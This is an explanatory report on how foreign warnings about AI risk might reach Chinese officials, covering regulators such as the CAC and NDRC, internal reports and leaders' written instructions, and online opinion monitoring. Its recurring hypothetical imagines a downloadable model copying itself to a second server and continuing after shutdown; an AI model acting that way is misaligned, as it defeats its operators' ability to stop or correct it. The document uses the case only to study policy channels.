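# How Foreign Warnings About AI Risk Reach Chinese Party and State Officials

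## How China's party and state decide on AI

Outside China, warnings about artificial intelligence circulate in research papers, open letters, forum posts and company reports. The harms they describe range from deepfakes and cyberattacks to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people can no longer stop or correct it. Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI systems, and the officials who regulate those companies work in a political system that publishes its decisions but rarely its deliberations. Whether a foreign warning has any effect depends on whether it reaches an official who can act on it. Readers therefore first need to know which offices exist, which ones outrank others, and who can approve what.

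### Party and state

China has parallel party and state hierarchies, and the party leads where they overlap. In the state hierarchy, the National People's Congress passes laws, and ministries report to the State Council, the cabinet under the premier. General Secretary Xi Jinping heads the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Below him are the Politburo Standing Committee, the full Politburo of about two dozen members, and the Central Committee.

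Part of this decision-making happens inside the ministries. A "party group" in a state body leads that body and must obey the party organisation that approved the group's creation, under the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央印发《中国共产党党组工作条例》* (2019). The *中国共产党工作机关条例（试行）* (trial regulations on the party's working organs) also allows a party office to merge with a state agency that has similar duties, or to share its offices, so long as the party committee stays in charge. The website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, carries the names of both the state agency and a party commission's office. The CAC reposted CCTV's *“十五五”时期我国将深化拓展“人工智能+”行动* (2026), a news item on AI plans, on that site.

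Central party commissions are committees of senior leaders, each responsible for a field such as cyberspace, science and technology, the economy or foreign affairs. They set direction and make ministries work together. The Politburo reviewed rules for them in June 2025. According to the state news agency Xinhua's report on the meeting, *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), the commissions exist to strengthen the Central Committee's unified leadership over major initiatives. Their members are busy, so an office does each commission's daily work. That office often sits in a ministry or agency that outsiders know by another name.

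### Which body does what

After the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, mapped the party and state bodies that decide on AI in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He calls parts of the map informed speculation, because outsiders can hardly see the turf wars and personal ties inside the system, and he describes his charts as simplified and incomplete. The rest of this section relies on his map except where it cites another source.

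The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has written and enforced most of China's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It also serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi used to chair the commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. For most of the past five years, the CAC's concern was the political risk of what models might tell the public. In the last two years or so, it has taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents.

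TC260 is a standards committee under the CAC. Its experts turn general rules into technical requirements, such as the tests a model must pass before release. In 2025, TC260 and CNCERT, a cybersecurity coordination centre also under the CAC, published the *AI Safety & Governance Framework 2.0*. It classifies risks at length and gives considerable space to extreme ones, including loss of human control. The framework now serves as a roadmap for new standards. Sheehan expects the committee's new working group on AI to become an important forum for the party-state's thinking about frontier risks. If he is right, the group's members would be the most natural official readers for a foreign paper on how to test for dangerous capabilities.

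The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and influences funding. Before 2023, its AI work was mostly about computing infrastructure. After ChatGPT showed that China lagged behind the United States, the leadership apparently told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries. This role has not been announced, and the one public sign of it is that the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a cross-government working group, but he cannot confirm this and does not know how well the coordination works. The NDRC also oversees the National Data Administration, which was created in 2023 and took some power over data from the CAC. Sheehan and others were told that the NDRC oversees CnAISDA too, the association that China presents abroad as its AI safety institute.

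The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) probably wrote the national AI plan of 2017, and its expert committees drafted early ethical principles. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has housed the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, under Politburo Standing Committee member Ding Xuexiang. MOST is now less involved in regulation and more in advising the leadership on where science is heading. Its remit therefore includes forecasts of AI's long-run course, but may not include proposed rules.

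The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes AI in industry, co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. Its June 2026 telecommunications programme is typical in setting targets for autonomous networks and computing coverage (Xinhua, *China issues three-year plan to boost AI integration with information, communications sector*, 2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, employs engineers and policy analysts, tests AI products and helps to set standards. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that CAICT's staff have worked closely with the CAC on AI rules. Someone at CAICT whose job includes reading foreign research may therefore also help draft a regulation.

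Two ministries that deal with foreign countries have very different roles in AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) runs AI diplomacy, and the head of its arms control department holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing AI for cyber vulnerabilities, but little else about its AI work is public.

The institutions that decide on AI have changed slightly since Sheehan described them. In October 2026 the state inaugurated a National Data Group, which China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) presents as support for the country's AI ambitions. The group is a company that will trade in data, while the National Data Administration keeps the policy work, according to The News' *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. The new company has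 no obvious effect on how China handles AI risk, and the NDRC's growing role in foreign affairs matters more.

### Who can approve what

Who can approve a measure depends on the type of measure. For regulations, according to Sheehan's 2023 account, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) brings an issue to the party's highest bodies, the Central Committee approves it as a subject for regulation, and the CAC then writes the draft, often with experts from think tanks under other ministries. Those ministries co-sign the final text, which commits them to enforcing it. The first binding rules on algorithms followed this process. The Central Committee called for action on recommendation algorithms in a December 2020 document, the CAC published a draft in August 2021, and it issued the final version that December, co-signed by three other bodies.

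Xi's role was to set the direction. Sheehan found in 2023 that state media had not described Xi as directing the AI rules, though they often describe him that way in other fields, and that many provisions came from scholars and think tanks. Sheehan's 2026 map likewise shows that the bodies above the ministries give political direction and approval but seldom deal with the detail. A foreign idea could therefore enter a clause of a regulation through a few drafters, but putting a wholly new danger on the agenda would take someone much more senior.

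A formal AI law would be harder to pass, since the State Council and the National People's Congress would both have to approve it. The State Council said in June 2023 that it would start preparing a draft. Two years later it was still only calling for progress on AI legislation, as the text in Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* shows.

That call came in a national plan, the second kind of decision. The State Council issued both the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan, which aims to spread AI through nearly every industry by 2035. In planning, the party acts before the state does. The government compiled the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* from recommendations that the Central Committee had already made. The State Council addressed the AI+ plan to every province and ministry, and the NDRC coordinates its implementation. Officials then write further documents for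 single sectors, including one on manufacturing that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. A warning that China is building AI too fast would have to change minds in the State Council or the party leadership, because everyone below them has orders to carry out the plan.

It is harder to name one body that decides China's diplomatic position on AI. The MFA led the Chinese delegation to the 2024 talks with the United States on AI, but MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission also sent people. The top leaders announce the large initiatives themselves. According to Fudan University, Premier Li Qiang and then Xi proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. When Xi met Trump in November 2026, Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump,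 calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The NDRC has meanwhile moved into this field. In July 2026 it and other departments issued an international AI plan, described in Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) reads the plan as the new organisation's to-do list. In November, according to Beijing Daily's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有38国加入* (2026), an NDRC official said that 38 countries had joined the organisation as founding members, and also spoke about the new AI dialogue with Washington.

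It is still unclear who will run the Chinese side of that dialogue. Sheehan thought Vice-Premier He Lifeng, a former head of the NDRC, was the natural counterpart to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that He Lifeng led the Chinese team in New York in September, where the two sides also discussed AI, but those were trade talks. The governments have since agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements still did not identify who would staff it.

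### Contact without power, power without contact

In Sheehan's map, the people best placed to talk to foreigners often have little power, while more powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to do so. The clearest case is the CAC, which writes the rules and has a direct line to Cai Qi. But it looks inward, cares most about content and ideology, and to Sheehan's knowledge has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. MOST, by contrast, sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister and former AI scientist, to the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, but a reorganisation that year began to draw the ministry away from domestic regulation.

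This is one informed observer's judgement, and he offers it as advice to American diplomats. If he is right, a Chinese participant in a conversation with a foreign expert usually still has to pass the idea on to someone who was not there and may see only a page about it.

### Five steps and the traces they leave

A foreign warning passes through five steps: it is noticed, put into Chinese, selected for circulation, read by a person with authority, and reflected in a decision. Suppose an engineer in Canada writes on a technical forum that, during a test, a freely downloadable model copied itself to a second server and kept working after she had shut down the first.

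1. Somebody in China notices the post, perhaps an analyst at CAICT or a contractor whose software searches foreign sites for keywords. The analyst might share the link, with a date. The contractor's agreement might list the forum among the sites it watches, which would show that the software could have caught the post and nothing more.
2. Somebody puts it into Chinese. A translation on a public account is the best trace of all, because it has a date and a wording that one can look for in later documents. An official who reads English needs no translation and leaves no such text.
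3. An editor selects it for circulation and cuts it to a page, possibly as a *neican*, a limited-circulation report for officials. The page stays unpublished. Outsiders learn of it through a leak, or because the institute that wrote it later mentions the fact.
4. A person with authority reads it. If a leader writes a *pishi*, a handwritten instruction, on the report, somebody may one day quote it. A leader who reads the page and writes nothing leaves no mark, so a lack of evidence at this step says very little.
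5. A decision reflects it. TC260 adds a test for self-copying to a standard, say, and publishes the standard. This trace is public and dated, but it need not lead back to Canada. A Chinese laboratory may have seen the same behaviour, or the drafters may have read a different foreign report. To tie the standard to the post one would want a citation, an unusual shared term or the word of somebody who took part in the drafting.

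The second and fifth steps are therefore the easiest to see, and anyone who matches a foreign text to a Chinese rule is usually guessing at what happened in between. The absence of a decision is just as hard to explain, because the post may have stopped at any step, or the right official may have read it and disagreed. Which official is the right one depends on the response. A CAC department might be able to add one more test to a technical standard, while a ban on releasing such models openly would conflict with the AI+ plan and need approval from far above that department.

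### Anquan

Even a published decision can mislead, because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English-language debates on AI, "safety" usually means preventing harm from the system itself, and "security" means protection against attackers or threats to the state. A Chinese official can use *anquan* without specifying which is meant. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to write an *anquan* self-assessment, which Sheehan's 2023 paper translates as "security", noting that "safety" would also work. Xi's 2018 demand that AI be *anquan*, reliable and controllable can be read either way. The CAC uses "content *anquan*" to refer to the political risk in a model's output.

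A reader who takes every *anquan* to mean "AI safety" will therefore see official concern about dangerous models almost everywhere, when much of that concern is about censorship or hacking. English translations hide the ambiguity because the translator has already chosen between "safety" and "security". The NDRC official who spoke in November 2026 said there had been several AI *anquan* incidents around the world that year. Beijing Daily's report does not name them, and the word could refer to a stolen password or to a system that had escaped its operators' control.

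Looking for the specific harm mentioned alongside *anquan* is safer than relying on the word alone. The 2025 framework, for example, refers to "loss of human control," which a reader can compare with foreign writing on that danger. Phrases about keeping AI under human control are more specific than *anquan*, but a reader still needs to check when they came into use. An expert committee linked to MOST wrote in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, that humans should maintain control over AI. A leader who uses the phrase in 2026 may be drawing partly on a recent foreign warning, or may be repeating Chinese official language from five years earlier.

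## Internal reports and leaders' written instructions

After a foreign warning is translated into Chinese, someone still has to select it for officials, and an official has to read it. Much of this happens through neican, internal reports on which leaders write instructions, called pishi. Outsiders know a fair amount about how this system works because officials and scholars have described it in interviews, but they know far less about any particular report.

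### From the writer to the leader

For *Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (2022), Zhao interviewed six officials who compile these reports, nine scholars and three university administrators. Zhao found them through personal contacts, and the officials all worked in city or provincial party offices. The account is therefore stronger on a report's early stages than on what happens to it in Beijing.

Suppose a professor in Hangzhou reads the Canadian engineer's post about a model that copied itself to a second server, and decides that officials should know. Her report would be about 6,000 words at most. It would briefly introduce the problem, propose a solution and name the body that should act. It would not need a literature review or supporting evidence of the kind a journal expects. If the engineer had hedged her finding, or described a test that was somewhat artificial, those details could easily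 be lost before any official saw the report.

The professor then needs a channel for her report. Her university, the city and provincial party committees, and Xinhua may all collect reports. One scholar told Zhao that a provincial government, a city government and Xinhua had all approached her. Editors at each level choose what to pass up. The General Office of the Central Committee, which handles the leaders' paperwork, is at the top. It receives material every day from provincial party offices, Xinhua and its own "direct reporting points". It edits what it selects into internal journals and circulates them among the leaders concerned.

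*Reshaping the State* (Tsai 2026) describes the General Office partly from interviews with its staff in 2017. The office's Secretarial Bureau works around the clock and receives provincial reports over confidential phone lines. It also limits how many it takes, and normally allows Guangxi, a region of some 50 million people, two items a day. If Zhejiang has a similar limit, a report from Hangzhou about a self-copying model would have to compete for a place with that day's reports on floods, protests and bad debts.

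The direct reporting points are local offices, enterprises and schools that can report straight to the General Office without going through their superiors. They exist because those superiors have reasons to withhold bad news. A staff member told Tsai that there were more than 200 in 2017. An AI laboratory with this status could send a warning to the General Office without first persuading its ministry or province.

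A few people can bypass the editors. Leaders correspond privately with people they knew in earlier posts, and the Secretarial Bureau forwards those letters unopened. Xi reportedly still hears from a farmer he met while working in Zhejiang. Tsai lists intellectuals among these correspondents, so a scientist who knows a leader this way could presumably write to them about AI without leaving a record in any journal.

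Cai Qi, who chairs the party commission above the CAC, has also directed the General Office since March 2023. He therefore oversees both the selection of much of the leaders' reading and the main AI regulator, and could act on a neican about AI if it reached him. Tsai notes, however, that the Secretarial Bureau often reports directly to the top leader rather than through the director, so it is unclear whether many reach Cai.

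The effect of a pishi depends a lot on its wording. A scholar told Zhao about receiving two. In one, a leader asked for the report to go to a named comrade and for a particular department to deal with the problem, and ministries quickly began an investigation. In the other, a leader asked "relevant departments" to study the report, and little came of it. A report that gets no comment may have no effect, even after the General Office has accepted it. One official said that tens of thousands of reports reach the General Office each year and that Xi writes on a few hundred of them.

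### Xinhua's tiers

Xinhua runs the best-known internal reporting service. Its journalists write internal reports alongside their public work, and Xinhua grades the reports by the rank of the reader.

| Tier | Publication | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestic Dynamics Proof Attachment | Politburo Standing Committee members and officials concerned |
| 2 | Domestic Dynamics Proof; Reference Proof (international news) | Provincial and ministerial leaders and their deputies |
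| 3 | Internal Reference | Officials at prefecture and department level |
| 4 | Internal Reference Selection (weekly) | County and regiment cadres |

The Reference Proof is the natural place for a foreign warning about AI. Xinhua's correspondents abroad contribute internal reports, some from secure rooms in Chinese embassies. The second-tier readers also matter, because ministers and their deputies run the bodies that write and co-sign AI regulations. A foreign paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities could influence those regulations even if no one in the Politburo hears of it.

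Chinese leaders have long received foreign news in separate bulletins. Schoenhals (1985), in *Elite Information in China*, pieced together the bulletins' early history from party documents on journalism and conversations with Chinese informants, including a Beijing journalist. Few foreigners, if any, had seen an issue of the main domestic bulletin, which he estimated had perhaps one or two thousand readers. A sister publication carried translations from the foreign press. Mao said he read both every day, however busy he was.

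Rules from 1953 required Xinhua's journalists to report facts in the domestic bulletin and leave out their own views and any demand for action. An academic's neican (internal report), by contrast, has to recommend something. If editors still follow this division, a minister would learn from a Xinhua item that a foreign laboratory had reported dangerous behaviour in an AI model, and from a professor's report which department should respond. Newspapers such as People's Daily also publish internal bulletins, and officials separately receive *yuqing* reports, which summarise online discussion.

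### From report to decision

Tsai (2015), in *The CCP's Neican/Pishi Model*, treats internal reports (neican) and leaders' written replies (pishi) as one pattern of policymaking, distinctive to China's authoritarian system. In this model, leaders who face no free press or contested elections struggle to find out what is going wrong, and their subordinates have good reasons not to tell them. Neican are meant to give leaders that information. A pishi then turns it into an order without the proposal having to pass through every layer of the bureaucracy.

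*Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* shows more clearly how this can work in practice. It is an extract from a 2014 book by Wang Shaoguang, a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Its best-dated case began in 1987, when Wang Jian, a researcher at an institute under the state planning commission, wrote a report proposing that China's coastal regions import materials on a large scale, process them and export the products. Xinhua submitted the report as a neican.

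In January 1988 Deng Xiaoping called for bolder and faster opening of the coast. The Politburo approved a coastal development strategy on 6 February, and the State Council held a conference on it on 4 March. On 18 March the State Council issued a circular that brought 140 cities and counties into the coastal open zones and raised the population of those zones to 160 million. Wang Jian was one of China's "Top Ten Outstanding Youths" that year.

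This chain is well documented, with a named author, a known channel and dated decisions at three levels, but it remains uncertain whether the report caused those decisions. The circular expanded existing zones, so the report recommended more of something the leaders had already begun to do. Deng may have wanted to move faster anyway, and the report may simply have given him a convenient plan. Wang Shaoguang quotes no pishi linking Deng's order to the report, and gives only the sequence of events and the statement that top leaders paid the report close attention.

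Of the other five cases, just one went through Xinhua. In 1993 it circulated a study of the state's fiscal weakness, and six of the seven recommendations became policy. Wang Shaoguang was a co-author of that study, so he is hardly a neutral judge of its influence. The remaining cases show how loosely people use the word neican:

- Thirty-two scientists wrote to the party leadership and the State Council in February 1984 to ask for an Antarctic research station. Several leaders wrote comments on the letter, and the station opened a year later on a smaller budget than the scientists wanted.
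- Cao Siyuan, who worked at a State Council research centre, got a delegate to the legislature to submit his draft proposal for a bankruptcy law in 1984. When 41 of 50 speakers opposed the government's bill two years later, he sent every member of the legislature's standing committee his book and telephoned each of them. The law passed with no votes against.
- Young economists at a conference in 1984 proposed freeing some prices while the state kept control of others. One of them briefed a senior economic official, and the State Council adopted the approach in March 1985.
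- Four senior scientists wrote to the Central Committee in March 1986 to urge a national programme in advanced technology. Deng wrote that the matter needed a quick decision, and more than 200 experts spent six months planning what became the 863 Program.

Cao is a good example of a policy entrepreneur, someone outside the decision-making process who keeps promoting an idea until officials adopt it. Officials took two and a half years to adopt his idea, and a written report was only a small part of the effort.

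Wang Shaoguang chose these cases because they succeeded, so they show that a report can lead to a decision but not how often that happens. They are also weak evidence about AI risk because none of the six authors or groups warned leaders that a technology the leaders were promoting might be dangerous. All six wanted China to build, reform or open something, and most of the proposals promised growth or national standing. The Antarctic letter is perhaps the closest to a foreign concern. China had joined the Antarctic Treaty in 1983 but could not vote under it without a station, so a foreign rule became an argument for a Chinese project. An AI warning would resemble that letter far more if it were framed as a reason for China to lead on testing or standards than if it were framed as a reason to stop.

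### The recruitment of academics and companies

Most of the report writers Wang Shaoguang discusses were insiders or eminent scientists. Since the early 2010s the party has sought reports from a much wider group. Its own reporters had trouble keeping up with complicated problems, local governments obstructed them, and research institutes inside ministries tended to defend their ministry's interests. Academics seemed more detached, but many were new to writing such reports. One told Zhao that when a ministry asked her in 2013 to turn a book into a 3,000-word report, she told the ministry to do it itself, not realising it wanted a neican. Politburo members later wrote pishi on several of her reports.

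The demand has two sources. The party set up 25 high-level national think tanks that report directly to the General Office. The General Office also ranks local party committees on the useful material they send it, and a low rank can hurt a local leader's chances of promotion. Under a 2012 scheme in Yinchuan, a provincial capital, every department had to file at least 20 items a month, which earned it 20 points. An item that the General Office accepted earned 25 points, and a pishi (written instruction) from a central leader earned 30. Meeting the monthly quota earned as many points as a pishi from a regional leader, so the scheme rewarded quantity as well as quality.

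Zhao and Ke Xiao give the resulting totals in *Does academic opinion matter?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review. Chinese universities submitted 8,878 reports in 2012, and party and government bodies accepted 4,407 of them. In 2021 universities submitted 44,874, and officials accepted 21,967. Zhao and Ke Xiao argue that the acceptance rate had not recovered to its ten-year average of 47.6 per cent by 2021, and that pishi were becoming harder to get. However, their own totals give a rate of about 49 per cent for 2021, above that average. The better evidence that pishi were becoming harder to get comes from an interviewee who said that leaders had grown more cautious about writing them.

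In these figures, "accepted" can mean that a city office took the report, not that a Politburo member read it. The data also come from a reporting system for the humanities and social sciences, so they would probably include a law professor's report on AI liability but might omit a computer scientist's report on loss of control. Zhao saw signs in 2020 that the party wanted more reports from the natural sciences, so the share from people who can follow technical work on AI may have risen since.

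Company researchers are harder to assess because the interviewees did not include anyone from a company. Zhao writes that staff of large private companies now regularly submit classified reports, and state-owned enterprises are among the direct reporting points. In 2018, a private think tank in Shenzhen wrote a report that won a pishi from Xi and, according to one official, helped set the outline of the plan for the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau region. Researchers at Chinese AI firms read foreign safety papers as part of their job and would be well placed to explain them to officials, but they would also know that an alarming report might lead to new rules for their employer.

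### What a pishi pays for

Academics have strong financial and career reasons to want a leader's written comment, or pishi. Some research institutions pay up to 100,000 yuan for a report that draws a pishi from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. The maximum is close to a year's pay for the average academic, who earned between 90,000 and 120,000 yuan in 2018. A report accepted by the General Office or its State Council counterpart earns 13,000 to 30,000 yuan. At Shenzhen University, a Standing Committee member's pishi counts in job applications for roughly as much as an article in a top-quartile international journal. A pishi from a minister or anyone more senior can exempt a scholar from the usual review of a national social science grant.

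These prizes could encourage writers to be alarmist, flattering or useful. Nobody outside the system can measure which effect is strongest, because that would require comparing reports that won a pishi with reports that did not, and the texts of both are secret. The interviews and the history give some hints.

Internal reports may be useful because they must propose a solution and because leaders say they want bad news. In 1995, as a provincial official, Xi wrote that reporting problems was the key to the party's information work. Zhao found that the party tolerates more criticism in internal reports than in public. An author whose report displeases a leader risks little beyond never getting a pishi from that leader or department. But the payments depend on who signed the report, not on what happened next. On the published scale, a scholar whose pishi led to an investigation earns no more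 than one whose pishi asked departments to study the matter.

Internal reports seem to flatter leaders mainly through their choice of subject. The General Office accepts only topics that leaders favour and consider practical and urgent, and Zhao concludes that scholars have been adjusting their research to match. Local officials sometimes suggest that an academic avoid a topic the officials would find embarrassing. Mao went further in 1962, when Xinhua's internal bulletin was carrying favourable reports on experiments that gave farmers more responsibility for their own output. He opposed the policy and, according to Schoenhals, forbade any more such reports. The reports may well have been accurate, but they helped the policy's supporters.

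Alarming internal reports may also have prompted leaders to act at least once, with terrible results. In 1959 Mao told provincial leaders that Xinhua's internal reports had exaggerated the 1957 unrest at Peking University and frightened him unduly. He suggested that the decision to launch the Anti-Rightist Campaign, a mass persecution of critics, was based partly on a mistaken picture of the situation. His remark was also a convenient way to share the blame, so it does not prove that the reports caused the campaign. But it does show that party leaders have long known that a frightening neican can mislead them.

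This suggests that the system rewards reports about problems a leader already worries about, provided they name somebody who can fix them. A warning that foreign AI agents had broken into company networks, with a proposal for the CAC to test Chinese agents for the same behaviour, would be a good candidate. A report that nobody yet knows how to control much more capable systems would be less likely to be rewarded, even if it were true, because there is no department to send the problem to.

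### Debate before the leader speaks

How freely a scholar can argue also depends on timing. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Howard Wang (2025) writes that officials and advisers may dispute a policy in the party's internal channels. Once the leaders have settled on a policy, they announce it publicly in a fixed phrase, or *tifa*, and officials show their loyalty by repeating the phrase word for word.

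Internal debate can be real. Two participants say that a group working on political reform in 1986 spent two days choosing a phrase to sum up its proposals. Leaders can also adopt phrases from below. In 2016 Xi called for a "world-class military", and Howard Wang thinks the wording very likely came from air force theorists who had written about a "world-class air force" some years before. But those theorists were responding to an earlier slogan of Xi's, and being free to develop his idea didn't mean they were free to doubt it.

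Howard Wang draws on published party texts, participants' recollections and other open sources, and does not analyse the more secret classified system. His evidence shows that the internal channels allow disagreement, but it is less informative about how much disagreement survives under Xi. Censors have reportedly begun to treat neican more like public news, and writers avoid criticising Xi's policies.

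The distinction suggests that advisers have more room to argue on some AI questions than on others. A neican against the AI+ plan would contradict a settled policy. Policy is much less settled on how to test a model for dangerous behaviour or who should be able to shut down an AI agent, so an adviser could use foreign research on either question without appearing to challenge anyone. The phrase "integrated approach to development and security", which party leaders endorsed after first resisting it, also gives the adviser some cover, because *anquan*, the Chinese word translated here as "security", can also mean "safety".

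### Reports on AI risk

Searches in Chinese and English have found no internal report (neican) on AI risk, no leader's written instruction (pishi) responding to one, and no institute claiming that leaders adopted its report on the subject. Such a claim may well exist, perhaps unnoticed on a departmental website, because universities advertise these successes. In 2020, for example, Shenzhen University posted a notice announcing that officials had adopted many of its teachers' reports.

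Internal reports (neican) stay unpublished, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that nobody has written such a report. In the early 2010s some scholars posted the contents of leaders' written instructions (pishi) online, and the authorities reportedly responded by classifying them. Universities alone had almost 22,000 reports accepted in 2021, when AI was already high on the leadership's agenda, so it would be surprising if none had dealt with AI's dangers. Many reports on those dangers would probably concern political content, data or cyberattacks, which officials were already regulating. It is much harder to guess how many concerned loss of control, or drew on foreign research about it.

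No public document supports the claim that a foreign paper persuaded Xi through the internal reporting system, and that absence counts somewhat against the claim. The older cases also offer weak evidence against it. Wang Jian became a public figure within a year of his report because the leadership wanted to celebrate the policy it supported. If a neican on AI risk had led to an equally popular decision, its author or institute might have found a way to take some credit. However, today's secrecy rules make that less likely than it was in 1988, and an author whose warning had slowed a favoured industry would have had little to celebrate in public.

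## Official monitoring of online discussion at home and abroad

A neican depends on an author who thinks a subject is worth a leader's time. Chinese officials also pay for *yuqing*, public-opinion monitoring, in which software and analysts track the internet around the clock and summarise what people say. This monitoring could pick up a foreign warning about AI before any scholar notices it. A separate, older system collects foreign scientific and technical literature. Leaked emails and public tenders show what some monitoring offices look for and, in one case, what an office chose not to pass on.

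### How analysts make a monitoring report

Monitoring starts with a list of keywords and sources. Police in Nanping, a city in southern China, paid $42,000 for a system that collects Twitter and Facebook posts according to keyword groups and lists of overseas sites. The Washington Post found this purchase when it reviewed bidding documents and contracts for more than 300 Chinese government projects from 2020 and 2021. Stars and Stripes reprinted the article as *China harvests masses of data on Western targets* (2022).

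When a post matches the list, the software raises an alarm. More than 90 per cent of the tenders with technical specifications called for an alarm system. Two analysts in Beijing told the Post that they received alarms by text message, by email and on dedicated screens.

An analyst then writes a summary. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) describes the format used by the propaganda department of one prefecture, a level of government between province and county. Each report gave the dates it covered, the number of posts analysed and an overall verdict on the public mood. It then listed the issues that had made people angry, in a sentence or two each, sometimes with a link. Two shorter sections covered trending topics and national news. The verdict was nearly always positive. Only 20 reports described the mood as negative, all in softened terms such as "tending toward the negative".

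Analysts show urgency mainly by how fast they deliver an item. Ordinary items wait for the daily or weekly report. One of the Beijing analysts said their unit reported the most sensitive viral trends to a 24-hour hotline at the CAC, the internet regulator. Four tenders for unrelated systems also mention direct hotlines to the CAC. In one of them, the propaganda department of Fuzhou, a city in eastern China, says reports to the CAC should include details of individual social media users.

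The CAC also writes most of China's AI rules, so an alert about a foreign warning could reach the agency best placed to act on it. But the officers who answer the hotline deal with posts that are spreading too fast, and there is no public evidence that they pass calls on to the staff who draft AI rules.

### Sellers and buyers

Some of the busiest sellers of monitoring services are state media. People's Daily Online, a unit of the party's main newspaper, says it serves more than 200 government agencies. Its operating income was $330 million in 2020, up by half since 2018, and it has won dozens of contracts that include monitoring overseas social media. Global Times, a nationalist paper in the same group, monitors foreign media for the Foreign Ministry and says senior reporters make up nearly 40 per cent of its monitoring staff. About six universities have set up departments to develop monitoring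 technology, and private companies sell it too. Police bought just under a third of the systems the Post reviewed. Other buyers included propaganda departments, state media, the military and internet regulators.

China's censorship helps explain why these buyers need a contractor. Guangdong's police wrote that they wanted People's Daily Online because it had servers abroad and could monitor more than 8,000 overseas media outlets without getting around the national firewall. A city office without such a supplier might have trouble opening the forum where the Canadian engineer described her self-copying model.

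Most of these customers want to know what people are saying so that they can influence it. Liao Canliang, chief analyst at People's Daily Online's opinion data centre, wrote in 2020 that the ultimate purpose was "to guide and intervene in public opinion". Pan and Chen add that propaganda departments must identify and report what the public is paying attention to, but have no duty to check whether a complaint is true. Officials could therefore learn from a yuqing report that a warning about AI was frightening people, and how many, but not whether the warning was right.

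A foreign warning would probably have the best chance of reaching officials through this system if it first became a controversy in China. These offices exist to report public outcries like the one over a face-swapping app in 2019. They would hardly notice a technical post in English that worried 40 specialists, however serious its content.

### What one prefecture left out

In December 2014 somebody leaked the emails of a propaganda department in a part of south central China that Pan and Chen call J. Prefecture. They found 2,768 emails from May 2012 to December 2014, and 643 of them contained monitoring reports that the department wrote.

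The department sent some of these reports to the provincial propaganda department, under subject lines such as "Provincial Leaders Please Inspect", and kept others for internal circulation. Pan and Chen could therefore compare the complaints that staff recorded with the ones they passed on. Earlier researchers had usually seen the files of only one level of government, so they could not tell what the level below had withheld.

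Pan and Chen focused on January to November 2014, when the archive is fullest. After they removed exact duplicates, 1,412 complaints remained, of which the department had sent 590 to the province. They coded by hand whether each complaint accused the prefecture government or one of its counties of wrongdoing such as embezzlement or violence. They also read the biographies of the prefecture's 14 top leaders. Six of the twelve counties were the birthplace or former workplace of at least two of these leaders.

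| Who the complaint accused | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| A county with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| A county without such ties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints, including those that accused nobody in government | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

The article's text gives 31 per cent for the prefecture government, but 17 out of 78 is 22 per cent.

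This pattern could have an innocent explanation if the staff dropped complaints that were minor or based on hearsay, that the province would hear about anyway, or that the prefecture could handle alone. Pan and Chen used a regression to allow for each of these possibilities. A complaint against the prefecture was still 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up to the province than one that did not accuse it. Complaints against counties with ties to the prefecture's leaders were 11 points less likely to be passed up than complaints against other counties. That difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard, so the evidence that the prefecture protected those counties is much weaker than the evidence that it protected itself.

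The prefecture's party leaders, not the provincial propaganda department, decide whether the head of the prefecture's propaganda department gets promoted. The department is also evaluated on how many complaints it collects and whether it reports regularly. Staff can therefore score well and keep their boss happy by sending up plenty of complaints about rubbish and school fees and leaving out those about the mayor.

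Pan and Chen searched the internet for the text of each complaint and found that the prefecture censored accusations against itself only on the websites it ran, which carried 16 per cent of the complaints. Most of the others stayed publicly available on national platforms, where the prefecture could not delete them. The complaints that officials did report to the province reflected real grievances, so the province received true but incomplete information. Pan and Chen conclude that officials distorted this information mainly by omission, and less by censorship or falsification. Omission is also less risky for officials, because a department that files its reports on time has formally done its job.

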